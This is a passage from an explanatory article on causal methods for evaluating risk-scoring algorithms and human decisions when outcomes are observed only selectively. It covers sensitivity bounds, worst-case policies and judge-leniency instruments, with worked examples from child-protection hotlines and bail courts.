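| None | 74 | 140 |
| 24% | 92 | 126 |
| 50% | 112 | 110 |
| All | 150 | 80 |

At 50% the estimate is nearly right, but only by coincidence. A county that chose the policy with the lowest estimate would investigate nobody and end up with the most harm.

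Recording the danger sign would fix the weights, because e(X) would then be 80% for calls with the sign and 10% for the others. Under the 24% lottery, the 20 harmed children in uninvestigated danger-sign calls would each count 3.8 times (0.76 / 0.20), and the 32 in investigated danger-sign calls would each count 0.3 times (0.24 / 0.80). With the corresponding weights for the other calls, the estimate comes to 126.

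### Giving the same workers different advice

A county is more likely to change its score than to dismiss its screeners. Its records show how screeners responded to the old advice, but each value of X always came with the same advice, so the data don't show how screeners would respond to different advice for the same X.

Zhou treats advice as an encouragement, which can change a decision but cannot force it. One of Zhou's examples is a trial in San Francisco that sent text-message reminders to people who had to complete an interview to keep their food assistance. The reminder mattered only if it led someone to complete the interview. For people with the same X, its effect is therefore the rise in the interview completion rate multiplied by the effect of completing an interview.

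Applied to a risk label, where a label R takes the value 0 or 1 and the new tool would assign r(X), the method estimates

E[Y] under r = E[ Σ P(D = d | R = r(X), X) × E[Y | D = d, X] ],

where Σ adds up over d = 0 and d = 1. The first factor is how workers respond to the label, and the second is what happens after each decision.

The method needs the exclusion assumption that the label affects the outcome only through the decision. This is plausible in Allegheny County, where neither investigators nor courts see the score. It could fail in the western county if the analyst recorded only whether the team investigated, because the score might also move a family from a formal investigation to the county's gentler, informal one. Recording which kind of response the family received would solve this.

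Splitting the problem this way helps when the software has never given a certain kind of family a "high-risk" label. The analyst can still estimate the effect of investigating such families from past cases, provided workers have sometimes investigated them and sometimes not. Only the workers' response to the new label is unknown, and Zhou narrows the possibilities by assuming, for example, that workers would respond similarly to similar families.

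But the second factor still requires unconfounded decisions. The usual way to avoid that assumption is to use the advice as an instrument, which requires randomised advice. Zhou argues that detailed records may explain most of how workers choose, leaving only a little confounding to allow for.

The thousand calls show how much can depend on that remainder. Suppose a new label raises the number of investigations from 240 to 400. The formula predicts 0.40 × 15% + 0.60 × 7.4% = 10.4%, or 104 cases of harm, so the label appears to do damage. The true figure depends on which calls the screeners choose:

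- If they add the 40 danger-sign calls they had been missing and 120 others, 80 children come to harm.
- If they add 160 calls without danger signs, the figure stays at 92.
- If they stop listening and choose 400 calls at random, it rises to 116.

The response rate is 40% in all three cases, so the formula gives the same result for each. A model of how workers respond has to specify which families they choose as well as how many.

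Zhou also assumes that workers will keep responding to each label as they did before, which Zhou says best suits small changes to existing advice. In an application to supervised release before trial, Zhou predicts that modest changes to a simple scorecard could more than halve disparities in supervision with little downside. The prediction holds only if judges do not react to the change itself. Kentucky's judges did react when the law attached a recommendation to risk levels they already had. A model of their past responses to those levels would have predicted no change. In the western county, teams consulted the score more over time while its effect on their decisions seemed to fade.

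*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) uses a simpler model for decisions made in sequence, in which an adherence level θ, between 0 and 1, describes how far people follow the advice rather than their usual practice. The best advice can change with θ. For example, an early visit might help only if a second visit follows, so if caseworkers often skip the second, a different first recommendation might be better. For a single decision, a constant θ reduces the benefit of good advice but doesn't change which advice is best. On a hotline, however, θ is unlikely to be constant, because screeners have most reason to override the score when a caller has told them something alarming.

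Guerdan and colleagues calculate a range for the difference between current decisions and an algorithm-only policy. They note that such ranges tend to be too wide to be informative when the new policy also depends on U, the unrecorded information. Giving the same screeners a new score would be such a policy, because they would still use U.

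## Bounding the answer when the information is lost

When nobody wrote down what the callers said, no method can recover a single correct estimate from the records. An analyst can still calculate a range that must contain the answer. Economists call this partial identification. The analyst can also recompute the range several times, each time allowing the callers' words to matter more. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis.

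### What the records allow by themselves

In the thousand calls with identical records, the county left 760 families alone, and 56 of them came to harm. Nobody knows how many of the 240 investigated families would have come to harm without an investigation. It could be anywhere from none to all of them, so the risk without investigation is between 56 and 296 in 1,000, or between 5.6% and 29.6%. The true figure, 14%, is inside this range. The economist Charles Manski worked out bounds of this kind around 1990.

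The same reasoning puts the risk with investigation between 3.6% and 79.6%. Investigating could therefore do anything from reducing harm by 26 percentage points to increasing it by 74. For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide because one of the two potential outcomes is missing for every family. It also always includes zero, so the records alone can never show whether investigation helps or harms.

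Data from more calls would let the analyst estimate the ends of the range more precisely but would not narrow it. Guerdan and colleagues point out that the width depends on how often workers made the decision whose outcome the analyst needs, so the range is narrow only where workers nearly always made that decision.

### Limiting how far the caller's words could shift the decision

The top of the first range, 29.6%, is possible only if every investigated child would have been harmed without an investigation, compared with 7.4% of the others. Screeners would have needed near-perfect foresight to choose cases that accurately. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, excludes such extremes by limiting how strongly unrecorded information can influence the decision to investigate.

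The model uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For the thousand calls, the odds of an investigation given the records are 240/760, or 0.32. The model assumes that the odds given both the records and the caller's words differ from this by at most a factor L:

1/L ≤ odds(D = 1 | X, U) / odds(D = 1 | X) ≤ L.

If L = 1, the caller's words make no difference to the decision and unconfoundedness holds. If L has no upper limit, the no-assumption range returns. A bound on harm follows in three steps, all for cases with the same X:

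1. Bayes' rule gives P(Y(0) = 1 | D = 1) / P(Y(0) = 1 | D = 0) = odds(D = 1 | Y(0) = 1) / odds(D = 1).
2. Among the children who would come to harm if left alone, the chance of an investigation is an average of the chances at different values of U. Each of those has odds within a factor L of the overall odds, so the average does too.
3. The risk that investigated families would have faced without an investigation is therefore between 1/L times and L times the risk among the families the county left alone.

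Applying the same steps to the children who would have stayed safe gives a second limit, which matters only when L is large.

The families who were not investigated had a risk of 7.4%, so with L = 2 the 240 investigated families would have faced a risk between 3.7% and 14.7% without investigation. Combining the two groups gives an overall risk between 5.6% + 0.24 × 3.7% = 6.5% and 5.6% + 0.24 × 14.7% = 9.1%. The table repeats this calculation for other values of L and for the risk with investigation.

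| L | Harm without investigation | Harm with investigation | Effect of investigating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 15.0% | +7.6 |
| 2 | 6.5% to 9.1% | 9.3% to 26.4% | +0.2 to +19.9 |
| 5 | 6.0% to 14.4% | 5.9% to 60.6% | −8.6 to +54.6 |
| 12.7 | 5.7% to 27.8% | 4.5% to 74.5% | −23.3 to +68.8 |
| No limit | 5.6% to 29.6% | 3.6% to 79.6% | −26.0 to +74.0 |
| Truth | 14.0% | 8.0% | −6.0 |

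If an analyst chose L = 2, none of the three ranges would contain the true figure. The whole range for the effect is above zero, so the analyst would report that investigations cause harm even after allowing for information that doubles the odds of a visit. With L = 5, every range contains the true figure, but the analyst can no longer tell whether investigating helps.

In the example, the true factor is about 12.7, because a danger sign raises the odds of an investigation from 0.32 to 4. At that value, the ranges are almost as wide as they are with no assumption at all. L = 5 is still enough to reach 14%, because 40 of the 140 children who would come to harm had callers who mentioned no danger sign. Any L above 4.75 would be enough, because the investigated families' risk without a visit was 35%, which is 4.75 times 7.4%.

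### Justifying a value of L

The data can't determine L, for the same reason they can't show whether unconfoundedness holds. One way around this is to raise L until the conclusion no longer holds and then ask whether an influence of that size is plausible. In the thousand calls, investigating still appears harmful until L reaches about 2.04. The agency must then decide whether something a caller said could have doubled the odds of a visit, and anyone who has worked on a hotline would surely say it could.

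The Allegheny software fault provides some evidence on the size of such influences. During the fault, the odds of an investigation were about 3.5 times as high for referrals whose displayed score was too low as for others in the same score range. Some of what the screeners noticed was probably in the county's files, so the ratio is only a rough guide to what callers contribute.

The analyst can also benchmark L against recorded information by leaving out one recorded factor at a time, re-estimating the odds of each decision, and noting how much they change. Kallus and Zhou (2018) explain in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* that the analyst then judges whether the data lack a variable that could shift the decision as much as, say, gender or age does.

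In the first invented table, of 1,000 families, the only recorded factor was an earlier referral. The odds of an investigation were 3 for families with an earlier referral and 0.82 for all families, so leaving this factor out changes the odds by a factor of up to 3.7. If the analyst of the thousand calls used that value, the upper limit on harm without investigation would be 12.1%, which is still below the true rate.

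Benchmarking relies on the assumption that the strongest missing factor is no stronger than the strongest recorded one. On a hotline this is doubtful, because the screener's decision depends largely on the allegation, and its details are missing. If the data include the category of each allegation, an analyst could at least benchmark against that, since it is the recorded factor most like the missing details.

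*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also describes a way to set L from outside evidence. Jin and colleagues reanalysed a study of American job training in which researchers had assigned eligibility by lottery. The lottery gave its own range for the effect of training. Jin and colleagues then chose the smallest L at which the lower end of the sensitivity range was no higher than the lower end of the lottery's range. This is a sounder basis than intuition, but only an agency that already has something like a lottery can use it.

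A single L also has to be large enough to cover the most unusual call. Kallus and Zhou suggest a "budget" for settings where hidden information matters only in exceptional cases. Each case may still depart from the recorded odds by up to a factor of L, but the average departure must stay below a second limit. This narrows the ranges, but the analyst has to justify two limits instead of one.

### Limits on harm instead of decisions

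In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Ashesh Rambachan, Amanda Coston and Edward Kennedy prefer to place limits directly on the outcomes. They argue that limits on past decisions are hard to reason about when people made those decisions, and often several people did. For example, a loan goes ahead only if the bank offers it and the applicant accepts, and a family gets a visit only after both a screener and a supervisor have considered the call.

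For the hotline, the analyst would assume that the investigated families, if left alone, would have come to harm between a and b times as often as similar families that the county did leave alone. Setting both a and b to 1 gives unconfoundedness, and widening the range between them as far as probabilities allow gives the no-assumption bounds. The marginal sensitivity model implies limits of this form, with a = 1/L and b = L.

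A supervisor might find it easier to say how much worse off the investigated families were than to estimate an odds factor for decisions. The two limits also don't have to be symmetrical. A supervisor who is sure that the investigated families were no better off than the others could set a = 1 and, if someone can justify the 5, b = 5. The risk without investigation would then be between 7.4% and 14.4%.

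Rambachan and colleagues also derive bounds from differences between caseworkers, or from a proxy outcome that is visible for everyone. A bank cannot see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid its loan, but it may see whether the person defaulted on a credit card elsewhere. The analyst then has to assume that the proxy matches the true outcome equally often for accepted and rejected applicants. This assumption would be harder to justify for a hotline that used hospital records as the proxy, because an investigated child's records already reflect the investigation.

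Rambachan and colleagues tested their method on personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. An analysis that ignored unobserved confounding suggested that a credit score was more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They calculated how much confounding would make this difference disappear. Here too the method gives a threshold, and people who know the bank have to judge whether that much confounding is plausible.

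### Averaging over possible confounders

Jung and colleagues assign each defendant an unrecorded number u that can affect the judge's decision and the chance of missing court. They place a prior, or initial probability distribution, on the strength of those effects instead of choosing a limit for it. Fitting the model to the data then produces a range of likely outcomes for any proposed policy.

Jung and colleagues used 165,055 cases of nonviolent offences from a large American city between 2010 and 2015. Judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 15% of these later missed court. Judges set bail for the other 31%, and 9% of these missed court. Jung and colleagues considered rules that would require bail from anyone whose estimated risk exceeded a threshold, and calculated the share of defendants who would miss court under each rule.

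The estimate that assumed unconfoundedness was below the band for rules that would release nearly everyone, as one would expect if the judges had set bail for people who were riskier than their records suggested. It was above the band for rules that would require bail from nearly everyone. The bands were narrowest near the judges' own release rate and widened as the rules moved away from it, because the data contained less direct evidence about those rules. Some rules still did better than the judges, releasing more people while fewer missed court.

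To check the method, the researchers generated artificial outcomes for the same defendants under both decisions and hid most of the recorded variables. The true results fell inside the bands whether the model used age alone, age and gender, or those two plus the number of missed court dates. The bands also narrowed as the model gained variables. An earlier method, which let a hidden factor double or triple the odds, often missed the true results and had to be tuned by hand.

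The checks are encouraging, but the court had recorded the variables that were hidden. Nobody knows whether a defendant's demeanour affects decisions and outcomes in the same way as a criminal record. Jung and colleagues warn that there is "no free lunch", because the information that narrows the band comes from the form of the model and from the prior. They assume, for example, that a higher u raises both the chance of bail and the chance of missing court. This amounts to assuming that judges tend to recognise risk.

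In the example of the thousand calls, the records would be the same whether screeners were skilled or visits were assigned at random and did harm. A Bayesian analyst would therefore end with the same relative probabilities for the two explanations as in the prior. If the prior reflects real knowledge of how judges or screeners work, the band is a reasonable summary of that knowledge, but it shouldn't be read as a finding from the data.

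### Only disagreements matter

An agency choosing between its current practice and an algorithm needs to know which is better, and this takes less information than evaluating each separately. Guerdan and colleagues use the fact that cases where both policies make the same decision cancel out of the comparison.

Suppose that doctors enrol 200 of 1,000 patients in a support programme, and that a proposed rule would also enrol 200, of whom 120 are the same people. The records show who needed the programme only among the 200 whom the doctors enrolled. Counting a decision as correct if it enrols someone in need or leaves out someone who is not, the patients fall into four groups:

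- For the 120 whom both would enrol, the two policies are right equally often.
- The same is true of the 720 whom neither would enrol, although nobody knows how many of them needed help.
- Of the 80 whom only the doctors enrolled, suppose 50 needed help. The rule then makes 20 fewer correct decisions than the doctors.
- For the 80 whom only the rule would enrol, the records contain nothing, so the rule could make up to 80 more correct decisions than the doctors or up to 80 fewer.

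In total, the rule makes between 100 fewer and 60 more correct decisions. If the analyst calculated a range for each policy and subtracted one from the other, the 720 patients would count as uncertain twice, and the range would widen to between 820 fewer and 780 more. How much narrower the direct comparison makes the range depends on the measure. Guerdan and colleagues prove that it makes the range no narrower for the share of enrolled patients who needed help, because no outcomes are missing among the patients whom both policies enrol.

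They tried the method on about 48,000 synthetic records of patients whom a health system had considered for a care-management programme. The records preserved the averages and correlations of real data. Doctors could see a risk score when they decided whom to enrol, and the test was whether a rule based on predicted medical costs would do better on its own.

Only about 1% of the patients were enrolled, so the ranges were useless without strong assumptions. The researchers therefore kept all 452 enrolled patients and drew 2,000 of the others at random, which raised the enrolment rate in the sample to 18%. They also assumed that unrecorded information changed the odds of enrolment by a factor of at most 1.2.

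Under that assumption, the rule did worse than the doctors. A smaller share of the patients it left out were correctly left out. This held for every group except white patients under 65, whereas the older method of subtracting two ranges reached a conclusion only for patients aged 65 and over. The rule also had a higher expected loss if missing a patient in need was ten times as bad as enrolling one who wasn't in need.

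The comparison shows that cancelling the agreements helps, but it is weak evidence about the programme. A factor of 1.2 is very small for doctors who have met their patients, and the enrolment rate in the sample is far from the real one. Guerdan and colleagues say that their findings are not a conclusive assessment of the policies.

The cancelling works because the analyst can compute the rule's decision for every past patient. Nobody can compute what the same screeners would decide with a redesigned score. Suppose a new label led screeners to investigate 400 of the thousand calls. The analyst would not know which 400, or which of them were among the original 240. With no further assumptions, harm under the new label could be anything from 0% to 69.6%. If a lottery chose the 400 calls instead, the range would be 4.8% to 49.6%.

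### Rules and scores built for the worst case

An agency may have to choose a policy even though the evidence gives only a range. Kallus and Zhou propose choosing the policy that does best, compared with a baseline such as treating nobody or following an established guideline, under the least favourable confounding that L permits.

Their method starts from the inverse-propensity weights 1/p, where p is the chance of the decision workers made. Since unrecorded information makes p uncertain, each weight can take any value from 1 + (1/p − 1)/L to 1 + L(1/p − 1). For an investigated call in the example, where p is 0.24, the ordinary weight is 4.2, and with L = 2 it can be anything from 2.6 to 7.3. For each candidate rule, the method finds the weights within these ranges that make the rule look worst against the baseline, then picks the rule whose worst result is best.

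The baseline's worst result is zero, so if it is among the candidates, the chosen rule's worst result can be no worse than zero. Kallus and Zhou prove that, if L is large enough, the rule will therefore do no harm relative to the baseline, apart from sampling error.

Kallus and Zhou illustrate their method with hormone replacement therapy for postmenopausal women. Observational data had suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but researchers stopped a randomised trial early because heart disease was more common among the women taking it. They trained treatment rules on partly simulated data from the observational study and evaluated them on data from the trial. The standard method produced harmful rules, while theirs improved on the baseline.

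Jin and colleagues show that Kallus and Zhou's worst case is worse than anything the sensitivity model allows, which makes Kallus and Zhou's rules too cautious. In the thousand calls with L = 2, Kallus and Zhou's weights give a maximum rate of harm without investigation of 10.1%, but the exact limit, which Jin and colleagues derive, is 9.1%. In their reanalysis of the job-training study, a method that assumed unconfoundedness would have trained nearly everyone, but as L increased, their rules concentrated training on people with more education and lower previous earnings. For Head Start, the American preschool programme, the standard method enrolled no children, while Jin and colleagues' method gave priority to those with low family incomes and less-educated mothers.

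Tighter limits are an improvement only if L is right. Suppose the county's baseline is to investigate all thousand calls. With L = 2 and exact limits, stopping all investigations would appear to lower harm by 0.2 points even in the worst case. The method would recommend stopping, and harm would rise from 8% to 14%. Kallus and Zhou's looser limits would happen to prevent this mistake, because harm rises by 4.2 points in their worst case.

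Edmonds and colleagues apply the worst-case idea to the risk score itself. They fit a score to the people who received no help, weighting each person to stand for similar people who did. Because the correct weights are unknown, they choose the score that fits best under the least favourable weights. The weights must stay within the factor L and make the untreated group match the whole population on recorded characteristics. The matching requirement excludes many combinations of weights that the odds limit alone would permit.

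Edmonds and colleagues add an assumption, called historical rationality, that caseworkers' unrecorded information led them, on average, to help people at greater risk. If so, the true average risk without help is at least as high as the records alone suggest. In their example, someone tells a homelessness caseworker about a history of domestic violence, and it never gets recorded. In the thousand calls, the assumption would raise the bottom of the range for harm without investigation from 6.5% to 7.4% when L = 2. The assumption would be wrong at an agency whose workers consistently misjudged some families, but they report that the method still works well without it in such settings.

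They tested the method on 15 public data sets, treating the known yes-or-no label in each as the outcome without help. They then invented past decisions that depended partly on that outcome, so that people who would do badly got help more often. The main measure was calibration error, the average gap between the predicted risk and the actual rate of bad outcomes among people with similar predictions.

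The best setting of their method had a calibration error up to 28.9% lower than that of a doubly robust method that assumes unconfoundedness, and up to 9.8% lower than that of a version that used only the odds limit and the correct population size. But with the strongest confounding they tried, the error was still 0.167, against 0.050 for a model with access to every outcome, and the predictions were barely better than giving everyone a risk of 50%. With no confounding, their method did worse than ordinary weighting. Its error was between 0.074 and 0.117, depending on L, against 0.061 for ordinary weighting.

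An agency that uses a score only to rank cases may need less protection against unrecorded information. Jung and colleagues prove that the ranking is preserved if judges release everyone below a fixed level of risk and the hidden variation in risk, measured in log-odds, is normally distributed with the same spread in every group. In their artificial bail data, rules trained only on released defendants did almost as well as rules trained on everyone's outcomes.

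They also give an example in which the order reverses. Young men make up 40% of defendants and have a 20% chance of missing court if released, young women make up 10% and have a 5% chance, and older people have a 10% chance. Judges require bail only from young men, and the data record age but not gender. The young people whom judges released missed court 5% of the time, so a model would rank the young as safer than the old, although 17% of all young defendants would miss court if released. The order reverses because risk varies much more among the young than among the old. The thousand calls fell below calls with a steady 10% risk for the same reason.

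## Using differences between caseworkers

The bounds stay wide because the records leave out what callers said. But the records usually identify the worker who took each call, and some workers are stricter than others. If a rota decides who picks up the phone, a family's chance of being investigated depends partly on which worker answers, and that is unrelated to how much danger the child is in. The worker's strictness can then be used as an instrument, as queue length can.

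### Two screeners, one kind of call

Suppose Ruth takes the 1,000 calls with identical records. She investigates 240, and 92 children come to harm. Omar takes another 1,000 calls of the same kind, and the rota alone determines which calls reach him. He is stricter and investigates 400, including all 200 with danger signs, and 80 children come to harm.

Comparing investigated with uninvestigated families is as misleading for Omar's calls as for Ruth's. Harm follows 12.5% of his investigations and 5% of the calls he leaves alone. But all of Ruth's calls can fairly be compared with all of Omar's, because danger signs are equally common in both. The usual estimate divides the difference in harm by the difference in investigations:

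effect = (8.0% − 9.2%) / (40% − 24%) = −7.5 percentage points.

The estimate now has the right sign, although nobody recorded any danger signs. It is the average effect on the 160 extra families that Omar investigates. Of these, 40 had danger signs and gained 30 points each, and the other 120 gained nothing.

Economists call this a local average treatment effect. It differs from the average over all the calls (−6 points) and from the average over the families Ruth investigated (−20 points). It would help a county decide whether its screeners should be a little stricter, but a county that wanted to replace its screeners with a rule would also need to know the effect on other families.

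When there are dozens of caseworkers, the analyst usually measures each one's strictness from their other cases, so that the decision on a family is not part of the measure used for that family.

### Contraction

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used the same variation to compare an algorithm with human decision-makers. They called their method contraction and introduced it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). They wanted to avoid guessing the outcomes of people whom a judge had jailed. It works as follows:

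1. Find the most lenient judge, whose released defendants provide the most outcomes.
2. Rank the people that judge released by the algorithm's risk score.
3. Move the riskiest from "released" to "detained" until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge.
4. Count the people still on the released list who missed court, and compare that number with the stricter judge's.

Suppose a lenient judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 people, of whom 180 miss court. A stricter judge hears 1,000 similar cases and releases 700, of whom 100 miss court. To match the stricter judge's release rate, the algorithm has to detain 200 of the 900 people the lenient judge released. If 110 of those 200 missed court, the 700 it would release include the other 70 who did. Using only observed outcomes, this gives the algorithm a failure rate of 7% of all cases, compared with 10% for the stricter judge.

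The 7% partly reflects the lenient judge's decisions, though. That judge had already detained 100 people, perhaps because of something said at the hearing. Suppose that, working alone, the algorithm would have released 40 of those 100 and instead detained 40 more of the people the judge released, 15 of whom had missed court. Its failures would then be 55 plus however many of the first 40 would have missed court, so between 55 and 95. The algorithm still does better than the stricter judge in this example, but possibly by only five people. The more the algorithm and the lenient judge agree about whom to detain, the less this matters.

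Contraction also cannot evaluate a release rate above that of the most lenient judge. If all the judges detain everyone charged with a certain offence, nobody learns how such people behave when released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding the experts' shared judgement to the training data in place of the missing outcomes when there is reason to think that their agreement comes from expertise.

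Contraction suits bail better than child protection. A detained defendant cannot miss court, so all the failures are among people the judge released, but an investigated child can still come to harm. On a hotline, contraction would count only the harm to children whose families were not investigated, and would assume that a stricter policy protected every additional child it sent an investigator to.

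### New York's bail judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied these ideas to about 550,000 bail cases in New York City. Judges there see the defendant in court before deciding. The algorithm used the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race.

The best-known results come from a simulation in which the algorithm chose whom to jail. It could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. To keep the jailing rate constant, the algorithm has to release some people whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. The simulation assigns them the outcomes of released defendants with similar records, which amounts to assuming unconfoundedness.

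Contraction checks that assumption. Cases reached New York judges more or less at random within a courthouse and a period, so the researchers could start with the people released by the most lenient judges and let the algorithm choose whom else to jail. The algorithm did better than the stricter judges, and this comparison uses only observed outcomes. The result supports the claim that the algorithm ranks people better than judges do, but it is weaker support for the exact percentages, which still depend on unobserved outcomes for people nobody released.

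Kleinberg and colleagues also tested whether the judges' unrecorded information improved their decisions. They trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the records. Replacing each real decision with the predicted one would have led to less crime, which suggests that judges departed from their usual pattern mostly because of noise. This result is an average over many judges, however, and some of them may have had useful unrecorded information.

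A judge may also care about outcomes the algorithm was not trained to predict, such as violent crime or racial inequity, so a judge who seems to predict badly may be trying to reduce one of these instead. In the simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

Guerdan and colleagues describe how later researchers turned contraction into a formal instrumental-variable method. Doing so made the assumptions explicit.

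### Random assignment

This approach assumes that nothing about a case influences which worker gets it. Researchers usually test this by checking whether strict and lenient workers receive cases that look alike in the records. A hotline could pass this test and still violate the assumption. In Allegheny, for instance, supervisors sometimes gave senior screeners the more complex calls, and this did not show up in the scores.

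A small imbalance in the calls assigned to each worker can greatly change the estimate. If Omar's calls were slightly more dangerous than Ruth's, enough to add 10 harmed children to his thousand, the estimate would become (9.0% − 9.2%) / 16%, or −1.25 points, and the estimated effect would shrink by five-sixths. Dividing by 16% magnifies any error in the numerator more than sixfold, and the magnification is greater when the workers are closer in strictness.

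A label that sets the default to "screen in" makes workers decide more alike, which reduces the variation an analyst needs to find out whether those decisions help. Data from before the tool was in use may be better for answering that question.

### Strictness must work only through the decision

A strict screener might also write a more alarming summary of the call, and the investigator who reads it might search the house more thoroughly. Harm would then differ between Ruth's and Omar's families for a reason other than whether somebody visited. The same problem arises with judges, who choose the amount of bail and the conditions of release as well as whether to release. If a strict judge also orders more check-ins, the defendants that judge releases may behave better than similar defendants released by a lenient judge.

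Nobody can test this assumption fully, but a county with mandatory (CPS) referrals could test part of it, because a screener's strictness can't change the decision on those referrals. If children in CPS referrals handled by strict screeners did better or worse than those in CPS referrals handled by lenient ones, either the screeners were affecting families in some other way or the rota wasn't random.

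### When workers differ in skill

The last assumption, monotonicity, is that workers rank cases alike and differ only in how much risk they require before investigating. Under this assumption, Omar would investigate any family that Ruth would. It is the hardest of the assumptions to believe when workers use unrecorded information, because some listen better than others and may therefore rank the same cases differently.

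Suppose a third screener, Helen, is as strict as Omar but a poor listener. She also investigates 400 of her 1,000 calls, but those 400 include only 100 of the 200 calls with danger signs.

| Screener | Calls investigated | Danger-sign calls investigated | Children harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 240 | 160 | 92 |
| Omar | 400 | 200 | 80 |
| Helen | 400 | 100 | 110 |

Comparing Helen with Ruth gives (11.0% − 9.2%) / 16%, or 11.25 percentage points of extra harm per investigation, even though no investigation in the example harms anyone. Helen makes many more visits than Ruth but 60 fewer to children in danger, and the resulting harm appears in the formula as an effect of the visits.

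If workers ranked families alike, two who each investigated 40% of calls would choose the same kinds of family, and their harm rates would match apart from chance. Omar and Helen both investigated 40%, but their harm rates differ by three points, so an analyst with data on all three screeners could notice that something was wrong. With only Ruth and Helen, the data would look the same as data from a county where visits cause harm.

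David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu found this pattern among radiologists who read chest X-rays for pneumonia. If the radiologists had differed only in caution, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would have missed fewer cases, but they missed more. The researchers argue that a less skilled radiologist who fears missing a case will sensibly diagnose more people and still miss more cases. A nervous new screener may well resemble this radiologist. The researchers estimated that skill accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in diagnoses. They address the problem by modelling skill and caution together, which lets them estimate both from the data but requires assumptions about how the two vary across doctors.

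Bail judges also seem to differ in skill. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation, and compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate so that leniency alone would not count as a mistake. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, so they either had useful unrecorded information or used the records in a way that the algorithm did not capture. Ashesh Rambachan looked for judges whose mistakes can be detected from the records alone, and estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic errors about misconduct risk given defendants' characteristics, as Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reported.

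These results suggest that a few judges benefit from private knowledge but the average judge does not. They also mean that the outcome of contraction depends on which judge is most lenient. If that judge is one of the skilled 10%, the algorithm starts from a group of released people that already excludes some of the worst risks.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, avoid assuming monotonicity. They begin by imagining a judge who releases nearly every defendant the rota assigns to her. However well or badly she judges risk, the people she releases are almost a random sample of all defendants, so the share of them who miss court or commit a crime is close to the average risk among all defendants.

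No such judge exists, so they estimate her result from the judges who come closest. The hotline version uses screeners who investigate very few calls. Suppose that three of them are as skilled as Ruth, so that two-thirds of the calls each one investigates have danger signs:

| Share of calls investigated | Harm among families left alone |
|---|---|
| 24% | 7.4% |
| 12% | 11.1% |
| 6% | 12.7% |

A straight line through the last two rows reaches 14.2% at zero investigations, close to the true rate of harm without investigation, which is 14%. A line through the first two rows reaches 14.9%. The estimate improves as the most lenient screener's investigation rate gets closer to zero. If a hotline's most lenient screener investigated a third of the calls, the line would have to extend far beyond the data.

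An analyst who distrusts the straight line can use that screener's calls to calculate a no-assumption range. The screener investigated 60 of 1,000 children, and 119 of the rest came to harm. Nobody knows how many of the 60 would have come to harm without an investigation, so the rate of harm if no child were investigated is between 11.9% and 17.9%. The same calculation for Ruth's calls gave 5.6% to 29.6%. Because calls are assigned at random, the narrower range also applies to Ruth's families.

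Either way, the result covers only Y(0). To estimate harm with an investigation, the county would need screeners who investigate nearly everybody.

Arnold and colleagues used the average risk to measure racial disparity. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants of one race and releases 800, of whom 160 commit misconduct. If the extrapolated average risk is 25%, 250 of the 1,000 would commit misconduct if released. The judge therefore released 64% of the defendants who would commit misconduct (160 of 250) and 85% of those who would not (640 of 750). Comparing these rates with those for another race shows whether the judge releases people with the same real risk at the same rate, regardless of what the judge saw or heard.

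In New York City, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 of these points (62%) remained when comparing defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The other 2.6 points reflected unrecorded differences in risk, so a simple comparison of release rates overstated the disparity between equally risky defendants. The method relies on the extrapolation being right and on misconduct being what judges should consider, but it does not need a model of how they decide.

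### Investigators on a rota in Michigan

Jason Baron, Joseph Doyle, Natalia Emanuel, Peter Hull and Joseph Ryan applied this approach to child protection, in a study of more than 200,000 reports of maltreatment in Michigan. Calls went to hotline screeners more or less at random, and the cases that screeners passed on went to investigators in the same way. The decision was whether to place a child in foster care, and the potential outcome was whether the child would be maltreated again if left at home.

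The method works much better for the decision to remove a child than for the decision to screen a call in. Investigators leave most children at home, so the extrapolation to an investigator who removes nobody is short. The study found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. Screeners accounted for up to 19% of that disparity and investigators for the rest.

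The disparity was concentrated among children who would have been maltreated if left at home. It could therefore mean that investigators left too many white children in danger, and removing fewer Black children would not fix that. Analysts who adjusted only for recorded information could not have distinguished the children who would have been maltreated from the rest.

The outcome still comes from official records, so it omits unreported maltreatment. An investigator who removes children readily may also arrange different services for those who stay home, in which case strictness affects children through those services as well as through removal.

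The same approach could evaluate an algorithm-only policy. The analyst would use only the cases the rule would leave alone and extrapolate across workers within that group. This would require many such cases per worker, which small agencies do not have.

### What remains when nobody randomised anything

Agencies without a rota can still ask the narrower question of whether their current rule is needlessly inaccurate or unfair. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies the frontier of possible rules, those that cannot be improved on one criterion without doing worse on another. The criteria are the error rate in each of two groups and the size of the gap between the groups on some measure of fairness.

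The paper shows that the data determine the frontier exactly under unconfoundedness and overlap. When "soft information" from interviews, free text or unlogged history breaks unconfoundedness, the data determine neither the frontier nor the error rates of a single rule. If fairness means giving the same decision to equal shares of both groups, a rule's fairness is still known, because it depends only on the rule and the records.

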